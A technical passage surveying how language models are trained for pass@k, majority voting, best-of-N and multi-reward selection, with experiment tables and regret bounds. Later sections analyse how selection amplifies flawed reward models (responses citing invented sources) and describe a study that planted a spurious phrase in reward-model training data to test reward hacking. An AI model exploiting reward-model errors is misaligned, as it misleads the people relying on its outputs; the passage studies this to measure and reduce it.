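With only one sample per adapter, n equals k, and Tang and colleagues' method would learn only from groups with exactly one success. If m of the k samples are correct, Mahajan and colleagues instead pick one of the correct samples at random, give it an advantage of 1 − m/k, and give all other samples zero. Every group with both right and wrong answers then produces an update.

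This no longer maximizes pass@k exactly. If all the policies were identical, it would maximize pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@k/k, which still gives hard prompts more weight, but less strongly. For k = 5, a prompt with p = 0.1 gets a weight of 3.1, compared with 3.3 under pass@5, and a prompt with p = 0.5 gets 0.94, compared with 0.31.

Mahajan and colleagues compared five adapters with a single policy trained on the same signal and the same number of samples. Arithmetic used a tiny model trained from scratch, and the other tasks used language models with 1.5 or 8 billion parameters. Knights and knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying, the Sudoku grids were 4 × 4, and GSM-Symbolic consists of grade-school word problems. The pass@1 for the five adapters is the average of their individual scores.

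| Task | pass@5, single policy | pass@5, five policies | pass@1, single policy | pass@1, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 95.5% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 32.5% |
| Knights and knaves | 90.6% | 93.2% | 56.8% | 39.8% |
| Sudoku | 74.2% | 80.3% | 40.9% | 34.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 85.5% | 90.4% | 52.1% | 56.6% |

Having more trainable weights doesn't fully explain the gain. A single adapter with five times as many trainable weights reached only 74.2% on Sudoku. Five policies trained separately with the same total compute also did worse on Sudoku than five trained together. The adapters trained together solve different problems. When each gave its most likely answer, 44% of the Sudoku problems were solved by exactly one of the five, and only 6% by all five.

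When Tang and colleagues' method supplied the training signal, five policies still beat one, but by a smaller margin. On Sudoku, pass@5 was 75.9% for five policies and 73.4% for one. On knights and knaves, it was 88.5% for five and 86.5% for one.

The single policy may be a weak baseline, however, because it was trained with n = k = 5, the setting that Zhang and colleagues found worst and advise against. Mahajan and colleagues did not test a single policy trained with PKPO or MaxPO on ten or more samples per prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain against such a policy. On Sudoku, the advantage also shrank from about 6 points with three or five policies to 2.2 with eight.

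Specialization also makes the system less flexible. Drawing each of the five samples from a randomly chosen adapter did worse than the single policy on three of the four tasks, because some adapters then answer twice and others not at all. A developer who sometimes needs a single quick answer would have to use one adapter. On the arithmetic task, even the best adapter was right only 63% of the time, while the single policy was right 93% of the time.

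## Can training anticipate majority voting, soft selection or several selectors?

Training can anticipate all three if the system draws independent samples and combines them by a fixed rule, but the evidence is uneven. Training for majority voting has raised accuracy by only one to four points, often within the margin of error. Training one model for several selectors has worked, but only in small experiments from one paper.

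### Why majority voting needs its own objective

Majority voting draws several responses and returns the most common final answer. It needs answers short enough to compare, but no verifier or reward model. Whether the correct answer wins depends partly on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model answers correctly 35% of the time, and the system takes five votes and breaks ties at random. The correct answer wins 24% of the time if all the wrong responses agree, and 63% if they all differ. Pass@5 is 88% in both cases.

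The gain from voting also depends on how a model's successes are spread across questions. A model that is always right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and always wrong on the rest gains nothing from voting, while one that is right 60% of the time on every question reaches 68% accuracy with five votes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) gives examples with real models. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, a mixture of three models was 0.05 points less accurate than the small model Phi-4-mini with one call, but an estimated 4.6 points more accurate with five votes.

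*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies using the majority answer as the reward when the correct answer is unknown. This is different from training a model for majority voting, and it can even make voting useless. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that, in an idealized setting, this reward drives a model to give its most likely answer every time, so a vote would pick the same answer as a single sample.

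### Giving credit for votes that matter

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, treat pass@k and majority voting as one problem, which is to maximize the average of some function f of k samples. For majority voting, f is the reward of the winning answer. Each sample's credit is

f(all k samples) − f(the other k − 1 samples).

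As in PKPO's preferred version, the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged.

A vote gets credit only if removing it could change the result, so the leading answer must be tied or one vote ahead. Suppose five responses give the answers 7, 7, 7, 5 and 5. If 7 is correct, removing one 7 creates a tie and halves the expected reward, so each 7 gets a credit of 0.5 and each 5 gets zero. If 5 is correct, each 7 gets −0.5, and training makes 7 less likely. When the vote is four to one, no response gets credit. On a problem with two possible answers, five votes split three to two 58% of the time if the model is right with probability 0.6, but only 8% if that probability is 0.9.

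Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the group's average credit from each sample's credit. They call this variant biased because it no longer maximizes the k-sample objective. It exactly maximizes the objective for k − 1 samples, so a developer can remove the bias by drawing one extra sample. For pass@k, the variant is identical to MaxPO with k set to one less than the number of samples.

The method worked well for code. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with k = 8 on about 12,000 competitive programming problems from CodeContests. The table gives the results on the CodeContests test set.

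| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, standard reward | 26.2% | 35.1% | 39.8% |
| Policy gradient, pass@8 | 20.6% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| PPO, standard reward | 24.9% | 34.6% | 41.1% |
| PPO, pass@8 | 21.2% | 41.4% | 51.0% |
| PPO, pass@8 with average credit subtracted | 22.6% | 45.1% | 56.3% |

The gains carried over to TACO, another programming benchmark. On its hard problems, training for pass@8 with a basic policy gradient raised pass@100 from 11.8% to 18.0%. The differences were smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model.

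The results for majority voting were much weaker. Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for majority voting on MATH, with four votes per problem. On the training problems, this slightly improved single-sample accuracy and accuracy after voting. On the test problems, it did slightly worse than standard RL. The variant that subtracts the average credit did slightly better there, once the model had moved far from the reference policy. With a 70-billion-parameter model on HARP, a set of harder competition problems, training for majority voting made little difference.

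One likely reason is that standard RL already provides most of the training that voting needs. It makes the correct answer more likely, which helps that answer win the vote, although any probability beyond what it needs to win is wasted. Large models also had few close votes to learn from on MATH, since the 70-billion-parameter model was right about 90% of the time on the training set with four votes per problem.

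Sparse credit also slows training. At the same KL divergence, the k-sample methods generally did better on the training problems, but they moved the model less per step. Tang and colleagues note that standard RL may therefore be better when the number of training steps is fixed.

### Compute Aligned Training: a formula in place of simulated votes

Ousherovitch and Tewari's method, Compute Aligned Training (CAT), calculates how much a sample affects the final output instead of simulating the vote. It treats the selection procedure as a function that turns the policy's probabilities into the probabilities of the final output. Let p be the probability that one sample is correct and q the probability that the final output is correct. In RL, CAT multiplies the ordinary gradient by dq/dp, the marginal effect of p on q. In supervised training, where the loss is −log q, the factor is (p/q) · dq/dp.

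| Procedure | Supervised factor | RL factor |
|---|---|---|
| pass@N | N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N) | N · (1 − p)^(N−1) |
| Majority vote | k · (N choose k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N−k) / q | N · (N−1 choose k−1) · p^(k−1) · (1 − p)^(N−k) |
| Best-of-N | same as pass@N | N · P^(N−1) |

For best-of-N, P is the probability that a sample scores lower than the given response. The supervised factor for pass@N is the same as in direct coverage optimization. For majority voting, CAT assumes that the correct answer wins if it gets at least k of the N votes, so q is the probability of at least k correct samples. In supervised training, the developer chooses k. In RL, CAT estimates it from the strongest competing answer. If that answer has 25% of the samples and N = 8, a response needs three votes to win.

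The table shows the RL factors for this case.

| Probability of a correct sample | Factor for pass@8 | Factor for majority of 8, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.59 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 | 2.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

Unlike training for pass@8, training for majority voting gives most weight to problems where the vote is close and little weight to those where the correct answer is far behind. The supervised factor, by contrast, approaches k as p approaches zero, so the hardest examples get the largest updates.

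### What the diagonal approximation leaves out

The exact gradient would include the effect of every response on the final output. CAT keeps only the effect of each response's probability on its own chance of winning, which Ousherovitch and Tewari call the diagonal approximation. This approximation is exact for pass@N, where the distribution of wrong answers doesn't matter, but not for majority voting.

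Their appendix gives a useful formula for what is missing. The derivative of voting accuracy with respect to the probability of any answer is N times the probability that the correct answer wins when one of the N votes is guaranteed to go to that answer. In the earlier example, there are five votes, 35% of responses are correct, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. Moving a little probability from that wrong answer to the correct one raises voting accuracy by 1.55 per unit of probability moved. Moving it to a wrong answer that the model almost never gives raises voting accuracy by 0.78 per unit. Spreading errors over different answers therefore raises voting accuracy about half as much as correcting them, although it doesn't change single-sample accuracy.

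CAT's supervised factor doesn't reward a model for spreading its errors across different wrong answers. The RL version rewards this indirectly, because it pushes hardest against wrong answers that are close to winning. In a small test, Ousherovitch and Tewari instead trained a model to separate each correct token from four alternatives sampled from the model. Its accuracy with 64 votes was 18.2%, compared with 17.6% for CAT and 16.2% for standard fine-tuning. Its single-sample accuracy was slightly lower than that of either method.

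In the paper's measurements, the approximation overestimated the learning signal, although the paper's discussion says it may underestimate the signal. The diagonal term was on average 24% too large for a majority vote of eight on 81 MATH problems, and 26% too large for best-of-8 on protein sequences. The measurement for majority voting doesn't cover the fixed threshold k, which is a further approximation.

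### What did CAT achieve on mathematics?

Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,000 MATH problems and tested it on 500. They gave every model the same two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, then three epochs in which the objective differed between models. For pass@N, they trained on answers without worked solutions.

| Training objective | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
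|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 15.8% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| pass@4 | 15.2% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| pass@16 | 14.5% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| pass@64 | 13.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

The standard errors are about 2 points, so the 7.8-point gain in pass@64 is fairly convincing, but the 2.3-point loss in pass@1 could be due to chance. Since CAT is the same as direct coverage optimization here, the result mainly confirms earlier findings on another model.

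The factors also helped predict which training N suits a given number of test samples. Ousherovitch and Tewari measured how closely the factor curves for two values of N overlap, treating all values of p as equally common. By this measure, training for 16 should overtake training for 4 at eight test samples, and training for 64 should overtake training for 16 at 32. In the experiment, the first pair scored about the same at eight samples (40.3% and 39.9%), as did the second pair at 32 (59.3% and 59.8%).

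Majority voting improved less. These experiments used easier problems and included worked solutions.

| Training objective | One sample | 8 votes | 16 votes | 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.9% | 23.3% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| Majority of 8 | 22.2% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 25.7% |
| Majority of 16 | 22.4% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Majority of 64 | 21.4% | 23.7% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Each model beat cross-entropy at the number of votes it was trained for, but only by 1.0 to 2.3 points, with standard errors of about 1.9. Ousherovitch and Tewari also tuned the threshold for each of these models, an advantage cross-entropy didn't have.

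The model trained for 64 votes did worse at 64 votes than the other two CAT models, possibly because of high variance. The best thresholds were 3, 4 and 26 votes for N = 8, 16 and 64, so the hardest examples could get up to 26 times the usual gradient when N = 64. The squared gradient, which affects variance, would then be up to 676 times as large. In RL, variance on hard problems grows with N² for pass@N, compared with N for best-of-N and majority voting.

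Worked solutions pose a more basic problem, because CAT uses the probability of the exact solution as p, although many other solutions lead to the same answer. If a model gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.8, the solution has a probability of about 2 × 10^−10. At such values the supervised factor for majority voting is almost exactly k for every example, so it no longer separates easy problems from hard ones. A constant factor can at most change the size of the training steps, and it is unclear what caused the gain of about 2 points.

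The same problem affects RL for pass@N. Training for pass@16 raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%, but the implementation calculates p from the probability of the exact sampled response and uses the supervised factor to reduce variance. That factor is close to 1 for long responses, so the method would barely differ from standard GRPO. The paper's largest gains came from training on bare answers, where p is the probability of a correct answer.

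RL for majority voting raised accuracy with 16 votes from 19.2% to 23.0% when training targeted four votes, and to 20.9% when it targeted eight. The standard errors are nearly 2 points, so the difference between those two results is only weak evidence that targeting four votes works better.

Ousherovitch and Tewari say that CAT can train for a large N with few samples, for example for pass@100 with four responses per prompt, and see this as a major advantage over the method of Tang and colleagues. This seems optimistic if p has to be estimated from those four responses. A problem with p = 0.01 should have a factor of 34 for pass@64. But the estimated p is either zero, which leaves no correct response to reinforce, or at least 0.25, where the factor is below one-millionth, so the problems that matter most would contribute almost nothing. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate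 of pass@k exists with fewer than k samples, which points to the same difficulty.

### Best-of-N training for proteins

CAT's best-of-N experiments used ProtGPT2, a language model that generates protein sequences. In the first experiment, the reward depended on how hydrophobic (water-repelling) the protein was, with a small peak at a hydrophobicity of about 0.35, a penalty around 0.50 and a higher but narrow peak around 0.75. In the second, the model had to generate a protein whose hydrophobicity complemented that of a given protein.

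| Training | First task, 1 sample | First task, best-of-8 | Second task, 1 sample | Second task, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 3.18 | 6.54 | 7.26 | 8.31 |
| Best-of-2 | 7.97 | 11.93 | 5.36 | 9.48 |
| Best-of-4 | 9.73 | 12.10 | 5.82 | 9.61 |
| Best-of-8 | 9.82 | 12.14 | 5.67 | 9.40 |

On the first task, best-of-N training tripled the reward of a single sample. Standard RL got stuck at the lower peak because sequences between the peaks scored badly. Best-of-N training gives bad samples little weight, so it could learn from the rare good ones and reach the higher peak. The second task had no lower peak to get stuck at, and best-of-N training reduced single-sample reward, as expected. With two samples, even the model trained for best-of-2 scored slightly below standard RL, at 7.64 against 7.70, and it did better only with four or more.

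### One model for several selectors

Different users may want different things from the same model, so Takakura and colleagues propose training one policy for several rewards, a method they call inference-aware meta-alignment (IAMA). At deployment, the system draws N responses and selects among them with whichever reward applies. The training objective combines the rewards obtained after selection, for example by taking a weighted average or the lowest, and subtracts the usual KL penalty.

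Their example has responses y between 0 and 1 and two opposed rewards,

r₁(y) = 1 − y² and r₂(y) = 1 − (1 − y)².

The first reward is highest when the answer is 0, and the second when it is 1. Training on the average reward, with no KL penalty, produces a policy that always answers 0.5. Both rewards are then 0.75, however many samples the system draws.

With best-of-N, r₁ selects the lowest of the N responses and r₂ the highest. Let C(y) be the probability that one response is at most y. The lowest response exceeds y with probability (1 − C(y))^N, and the highest is at most y with probability C(y)^N. Maximizing the average reward then means minimizing

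∫ [y · (1 − C(y))^N + (1 − y) · C(y)^N] dy, with y from 0 to 1.

The best value of C(y) can be found separately for each y by setting the derivative to zero, which gives

(C(y) / (1 − C(y)))^(N−1) = y / (1 − y).

The resulting C(y) rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it is a valid distribution. For N = 2, C(y) = y, and the best policy spreads its responses evenly over the interval. The average reward after selection is 0.83. For N = 4, 65% of responses lie within 0.1 of either end, and the average reward is 0.95. For N = 8, the share near the ends is 84%.

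The policy becomes more extreme only as N grows because a small set of samples may miss one end. If a policy answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the system draws two samples, both are wrong a quarter of the time. The average reward is then 0.75, no better than always answering 0.5.

A developer could instead train one model per reward, but would have to store them all and know which one each user needs. With IAMA, users can make the selection themselves. A user could also describe the preference in the prompt, which needs only one sample, but Takakura and colleagues argue that this may fail for preferences that are hard to put into words. The case for IAMA is weaker when the preference is easy to state, such as wanting a short answer.

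### Non-linear GRPO

InfAlign's fixed transformation can't handle this objective, because it assumes a single reward. Takakura and colleagues instead recalculate the reward at every training step. Their algorithm, non-linear GRPO, works as follows:

1. Draw M responses to a prompt from the current policy and score them.
2. Use these samples to estimate the objective's first-order variation, the rate at which the objective rises as a given response becomes more likely.
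3. Give that rate to GRPO as the response's reward, update the policy and repeat.

For best-of-N, the rate is the one from the discussion of the RLHF optimum,

−∫ N · C(r)^(N−1) dr, with r from the response's reward to the maximum,

where C(r) is now the share of sampled responses that score at most r. With several rewards, the algorithm calculates this for each one and combines the results.

Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 5 and 9, and the system will use best-of-4. Between 5 and 9, C(r) is 0.75 and the weight is 4 × 0.75³ = 1.69, so the gap of 4 becomes 6.75. Between 2 and 5 the weight is 0.5, and the gap of 3 becomes 1.5. The gap between 1 and 2 shrinks to 0.06. Relative to the best response, the new rewards are −8.31, −8.25, −6.75 and 0.

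M can be smaller than N, unlike in PKPO, but the estimate is then biased. Takakura and colleagues tested this on a simple distribution with a known answer and found that the bias nearly disappeared once M reached N. They also proved that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, but the bound is loose. For N = 4, M = 8 and rewards between 0 and 1, it allows a typical error of 4.2, while the rate can vary by at most 4, so the experiments are better evidence that eight samples are enough.

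### Why convergence depends on concavity

The expected reward after best-of-N is concave in the policy, and it stays concave when the objective averages several rewards or takes the lowest. A concave objective with a KL penalty has a single peak, so small uphill steps can't get stuck below it. Takakura and colleagues prove that non-linear GRPO approaches the optimum exponentially fast if β is positive and each step is exact. With estimated rates and imperfect steps, it gets within a distance of the optimum that depends on the size of the errors. The proof assumes the policy can take any form, but a network's shared weights limit the policies it can represent.

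Worst-of-N is convex in the policy, so training can get stuck at a poor local optimum. Suppose a prompt has one good response with reward 1 and one bad response with reward 0, and the reference policy gives the good one 10% of the time. With worst-of-4 and β = 0.3, the objective is p⁴ minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability of the good response. The best policy gives the good response more than 99.9% of the time and reaches an objective of 0.31. But the objective has another peak at p = 0.101, where it is only 0.0001. Training that starts from the reference policy will stay there, because when p is low, a small increase in p barely raises the chance that all four samples are good.

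Soft best-of-N also lacks the guarantee. It picks one of the samples at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), so a lower temperature τ favors high scores more strongly. With many samples, the output follows the policy reweighted by exp(r/τ). This distribution has the same form as an RLHF optimum, with the trained policy as the reference policy and τ as β. The expected reward is then a ratio of two averages over the policy, and such a ratio is generally not concave.

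The first-order variation for soft best-of-N is

exp(r(y)/τ) · (r(y) − r̄) / Z,

where r̄ is the average reward of the selected output and Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over the policy's responses. Responses better than r̄ get a positive value and worse ones a negative value, but the lowest value goes to responses exactly τ below r̄. With τ = 0.1 and r̄ = 0.8, a response with reward 0.2 gets only 4% of the penalty of one with reward 0.7, because the selection step will almost never pick it. Training for soft selection therefore prefers a terrible response to a mediocre one. Best-of-N training may be nearly indifferent between them, but it never reverses their order.

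Non-linear GRPO can still run on objectives that are not concave, and Takakura and colleagues used it for soft best-of-N with apparent success.

### Experiments with length, helpfulness and harmlessness

In the length experiment, Takakura and colleagues reproduced the example of opposed rewards in a real model. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct with one reward for responses of about 50 tokens and another for responses of about 150. Standard GRPO on the average reward produced responses of about 100 tokens, which suited neither preference. Non-linear GRPO produced both short and long responses, and the lengths moved further apart as N rose from 2 to 16. Training for soft best-of-N had the same effect, and the effect was stronger at lower temperatures.

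For a more realistic test, they trained a version of Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model, to be helpful and harmless. They used two 4-billion-parameter reward models for training and larger ones for evaluation. All methods had a target KL divergence of 0.1. With one sample, IAMA did no better than standard training on a weighted sum of the two rewards. With best-of-4, it achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness. The pattern was the same with best-of-8 and with Mistral 7B. The comparison did not include a separate model for each reward or a model given the preference in its prompt.

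Training for two selectors is also riskier when one selects for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness than when they select for short and long answers. Either length is acceptable, but a policy that varies its responses to suit both helpfulness and harmlessness selectors may produce some that are helpful but harmful and others that are harmless but useless. Anyone who selects only for helpfulness could then find a harmful response more easily. A safer design would apply the harmlessness reward to every response and leave only the other preferences to selection.

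### Tree search and agents

These methods work because the samples are independent and the rule that combines them is simple. Tree search has neither property. It generates partial solutions, scores them and decides which to extend, so each sample depends on earlier ones. Removing one step to measure its contribution would change everything the search did afterward. Tang and colleagues mention self-correction and reflection as similar cases, because later responses build on earlier ones and don't all play the same role.

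CAT needs a formula for the probability that the final output is correct. Ousherovitch and Tewari say that tree search may not have a simple one, and that deriving one for complex agents may be impossible. An agent's result also depends on its tools and environment, such as a website that changes between visits.

IAMA formally covers any procedure that turns one policy into another, but non-linear GRPO still has to estimate the first-order variation. Takakura and colleagues point out that the number of samples this requires can grow exponentially with the dimension of the response space. Best-of-N avoids this because it depends only on the scores, which are single numbers. Their framework includes majority voting in principle, but their experiments don't include it. The formula from the CAT appendix would give the missing rate, but Ousherovitch and Tewari warn that estimating it from a small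 batch could make training unstable.

A developer can still run the whole search or agent during training and reward every step for the final result. This is ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning, and it needs no formula for the procedure. But a useless step then gets the same reward as the one that solved the problem, and each training example takes as much compute as a full run of the system.

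## What happens when the selector's reward model is wrong?

Training for selection can make a flawed reward model more harmful. Best-of-N and transformations such as e^(10u) both favor the responses that the reward model scores highest, which include the ones it overrates. In the example below, two overrated responses per thousand are enough to cancel the advantage of e^(10u) over the identity. There is theory on how selection degrades with a flawed reward model, but it assumes a fixed policy, so the effects of also training on that model mostly have to be inferred.

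### An example with a few overrated responses

Suppose 0.2% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt cite invented sources. The reward model ranks these responses above all others, but people would rank them last. A developer trains the policy on this reward model with a KL budget of ln 2, as in the earlier examples, and then uses the same reward model to pick the best of four samples. The selected response cites invented sources whenever at least one of the four samples does.

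An overrated output wins its comparison according to the reward model but loses it according to people. The true win rate is therefore the reward model's win rate, minus the chance that the trained policy's output is overrated, plus the chance that the reference policy's output is overrated. The chance for the reference policy is 0.8% after best-of-4. The table comes from a calculation with InfAlign's formulas, not from an experiment.

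| Reward transformation | Overrated, one sample | Overrated, best-of-4 | Best-of-4 win rate, reward model | Best-of-4 win rate, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log u (distillation) | 0.9% | 3.4% | 0.812 | 0.786 |
| u (identity) | 1.1% | 4.1% | 0.836 | 0.802 |
| e^(5u) | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.888 | 0.818 |
| e^(10u) | 3.0% | 11.5% | 0.904 | 0.797 |

The effects of training and selection multiply. Selection alone raises the share of overrated outputs from 0.2% to 0.8%, and training with e^(10u) alone raises it to 3.0%. Together they raise it to 11.5%. e^(10u) still scores best of the four on the reward model, so a developer who looks only at that score wouldn't notice the problem.

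If one response per thousand were overrated instead of two, e^(10u) would still have a true lead over the identity, 0.848 to 0.819. The best transformation therefore depends on the error rate, which developers seldom know, so a milder transformation such as e^(5u) is a reasonable hedge.

The example uses the harsh assumption that every error is at the very top of the scale. But the overrated responses don't have to be terrible to do this damage, because a response of median quality loses to the reference policy's best-of-4 output 94% of the time.

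### How best-of-N degrades as N grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze selection with an imperfect reward model r̂ when the goal is a high true reward r*. Both rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Regret is the expected true reward of a good comparison policy π* minus that of the selected response. For each prompt, the result depends on two quantities:

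- ε² is the mean squared difference between r̂ and r* over the reference policy's responses.
- C is the coverage coefficient, the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from π*. If π* spreads its probability evenly over the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, C is 100. This is a different quantity from pass@k, which also goes by the name of coverage.

If N is large enough relative to C, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

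R_max · C · ln(R_max/ε)/N + √(N · ε²),

leaving out constant factors. The first term falls with N because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a response as good as those of π*. The second term rises because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The mean squared error of the selected responses can therefore be N times as large, and the average error is at most the square root of that.

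If we ignore the logarithm and set C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the first term is almost zero, but the second is 1, which is the whole range of the reward.

Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the regret of best-of-N does grow as √(N · ε²), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no selection method can guarantee a regret below ¼ · √(C · ε²) in every case. Best-of-N can miss this limit even with the best N, because its regret may shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. It comes close when the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) has a modest upper bound for every response, not just on average. Huang and colleagues expect this stricter condition to be a drawback in general, because the largest ratio can be far greater than the average.

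Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each response a weight of max(0, (r̂(y) − c)/η). It uses N samples to find the cutoff c at which the weights average 1, then uses rejection sampling to draw a response with probability proportional to its weight. The weight rises only linearly with the score, so a few extreme scores can't dominate. The regret is at most about

√(C · ε²) + η · C + ε²/η,

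and η = ε/√C brings it down to the order of the theoretical limit. N doesn't appear in this bound, so drawing more samples than necessary is safe. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, best-of-N first gained accuracy and then lost it as N grew, while the pessimistic method kept its gains.

### Why win rate gives a more favorable verdict

A year later, Block reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They replace expected reward with the win rate against a single reference response. They measure the reward model's error, ε_pw, as the probability that it disagrees with the true reward about which of two reference responses is better, counting a tie under only one of the two rewards as half a disagreement. In the example above, ε_pw is about 0.004.

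This measure depends only on the order of the rewards, as does best-of-N. Mean squared error also depends on their values, and there may be no true numerical reward to measure against, since reward models usually learn from comparisons.

In place of C, they use

E_M = Σ max(0, π*(y) − M · π_ref(y)), summed over responses,

which is the part of π* that exceeds M times the reference policy. If π* is spread evenly over the best 1%, E_M is 0.5 for M = 50 and zero from M = 100. The regret in win rate is at most about

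N · ε_pw · L + E_(N/L), where L = ln(1/ε_pw).

They also prove that, for any selection method, there are cases where the regret is at least about M · ε_pw + E_M at the best possible M, so well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This differs from the earlier result because regret is measured here by win rate. The earlier worst cases relied on rare responses with very different true rewards, but under win rate a disastrous response counts no more than any other lost comparison.

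Sriraman and Block add that well-tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat the pessimistic method in Huang and colleagues' experiments, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. That supports best-of-N for ordinary use if the developer can tune N. But win rate is a poor guide where a few terrible outputs matter more than many slightly better ones, as in safety, and the first analysis seems more relevant there.

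The new bound still rises with N, so best-of-N can exploit errors in the reward model. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of the samples. The regret is then at most about E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N, which doesn't grow with N. Suppose a developer draws 400 samples from the policy trained with e^(10u) in the example. Best-of-400 would almost certainly return an overrated response, but a random pick from the top quarter would be overrated only 12% of the time. The rule is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism, which can be arbitrarily worse by this measure. Developers still need to tune M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a developer doesn't need protection against a large N.

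### Does soft selection help?

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study how soft best-of-N, which weights the samples by exp(r̂/τ), copes with a flawed reward model. They assume that both r̂ and r* are calibrated rewards and measure the error by

ε_τ = τ · ln E[exp((r* − r̂)²/τ)],

averaged over the reference policy's responses. At high temperatures this is close to the mean squared error, and as τ approaches zero it becomes the largest squared error of any response. If 0.2% of responses have an error of 1 and the rest have none, ε_τ is 0.003 at τ = 1, 0.38 at τ = 0.1 and 1 in the limit.

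Let C_r̂ be 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of the responses that the reward model scores highest, and let C_r* be the same for the true reward. The regret against the best possible policy is at most

√ε_τ · (√C_r̂ + √C_r*) + 2√(½ · ln(1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/N)) + τ · ln C_r*.

For ordinary best-of-N, the last term disappears and ε_τ becomes the largest squared error. Softening reduces the influence of the worst errors but adds the last term to the bound. When the reward model is accurate, softening only adds that term, so best-of-N has the better bound.

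This bound doesn't grow with N, but it is often too loose to be useful. If the best response has a probability of one in a thousand under both rewards and the largest error is 1, the bound for best-of-N is above 63, while regret can't exceed 1. The assumptions also conflict, because exactly uniform calibrated rewards require a continuum of responses, in which the best response has zero probability and the bound is infinite. Soft selection's smaller upper bound doesn't prove that its regret is lower.

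Aminian and colleagues drew up to 256 responses per prompt from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and had another language model judge how harmless the selected responses were. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and softer selection reduced the decline. But a better reward model helped far more than softer selection. All the scores with the weak reward model lay roughly between 0.48 and 0.52, whereas those with a strong one ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85.

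### What do the bounds imply for training?

These three analyses leave the generating policy unchanged, so applying them to selection-aware training is an inference. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) does make a connection by describing inference-aware fine-tuning as a way to improve coverage of good responses. But training also changes how often the policy produces responses that the reward model misjudges, so both C and ε² change.

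In the example, π* spreads its probability evenly over the truly best 1% of the reference policy's responses, and each overrated response has an error of 1 while the rest have none.

| Policy that generates the samples | C | ε² | C · ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Trained with the identity | 20 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Trained with e^(10u) | 8 | 0.030 | 0.25 |

Training with e^(10u) makes the best responses much more common, but it makes the overrated ones more common by a similar factor. Huang and colleagues' limit depends on C · ε², which doesn't improve. By this worst-case measure, training on the selector's reward model mostly reduces the number of samples needed at inference and doesn't raise the quality that selection can guarantee.

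Far fewer outputs are overrated if the selector is a second reward model with unrelated errors. Suppose it also overrates 0.2% of responses, but these are spread evenly over the first model's scale. Training then doesn't make them more common, so ε² for the selector stays at 0.002 and C · ε² falls to 0.016. After best-of-4, about 0.8% of outputs are overrated instead of 11.5%, because the second model rejects the responses that only the first one overrates.

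Sriraman and Block's argument leads to a similar conclusion. Their error term uses the fact that best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If training has already made some responses up to D times as likely, this limit rises from N to N · D. D is 5.3 for the identity and 15.6 for e^(10u), so for best-of-4 the limit is 21 and 62, respectively.

Both policies have the same KL divergence, so a KL budget alone doesn't limit this risk. The chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared density ratio minus one, is more sensitive to it. It is 1.7 for the identity and 3.3 for e^(10u). A developer could therefore check the largest density ratio or the chi-squared divergence as well as the KL divergence. Collecting new comparisons on the trained policy's responses would also help, because the reward model could then learn from the kind of responses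 it will have to rank.

### Does calibration reduce reward hacking?

Balashankar and colleagues argue that calibration makes a reward model harder to exploit. To test this, they planted a false clue in the training data by starting the preferred responses with "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for harmlessness and "Sure" for helpfulness. They then tested the reward models on pairs in which the phrase appeared on the response that people had not preferred, so a model that had learned to reward the phrase would choose wrongly. The calibrated models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones, but the paper reports this result in a chart and gives no figures in the text.

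The result is hard to interpret because exact calibration preserves the order of responses to the same prompt, so it can't change accuracy on pairs of those responses. The difference must come from how Balashankar and colleagues trained or estimated the calibrated scores. Because exact calibration preserves this order, best-of-N also picks the same response with or without it.

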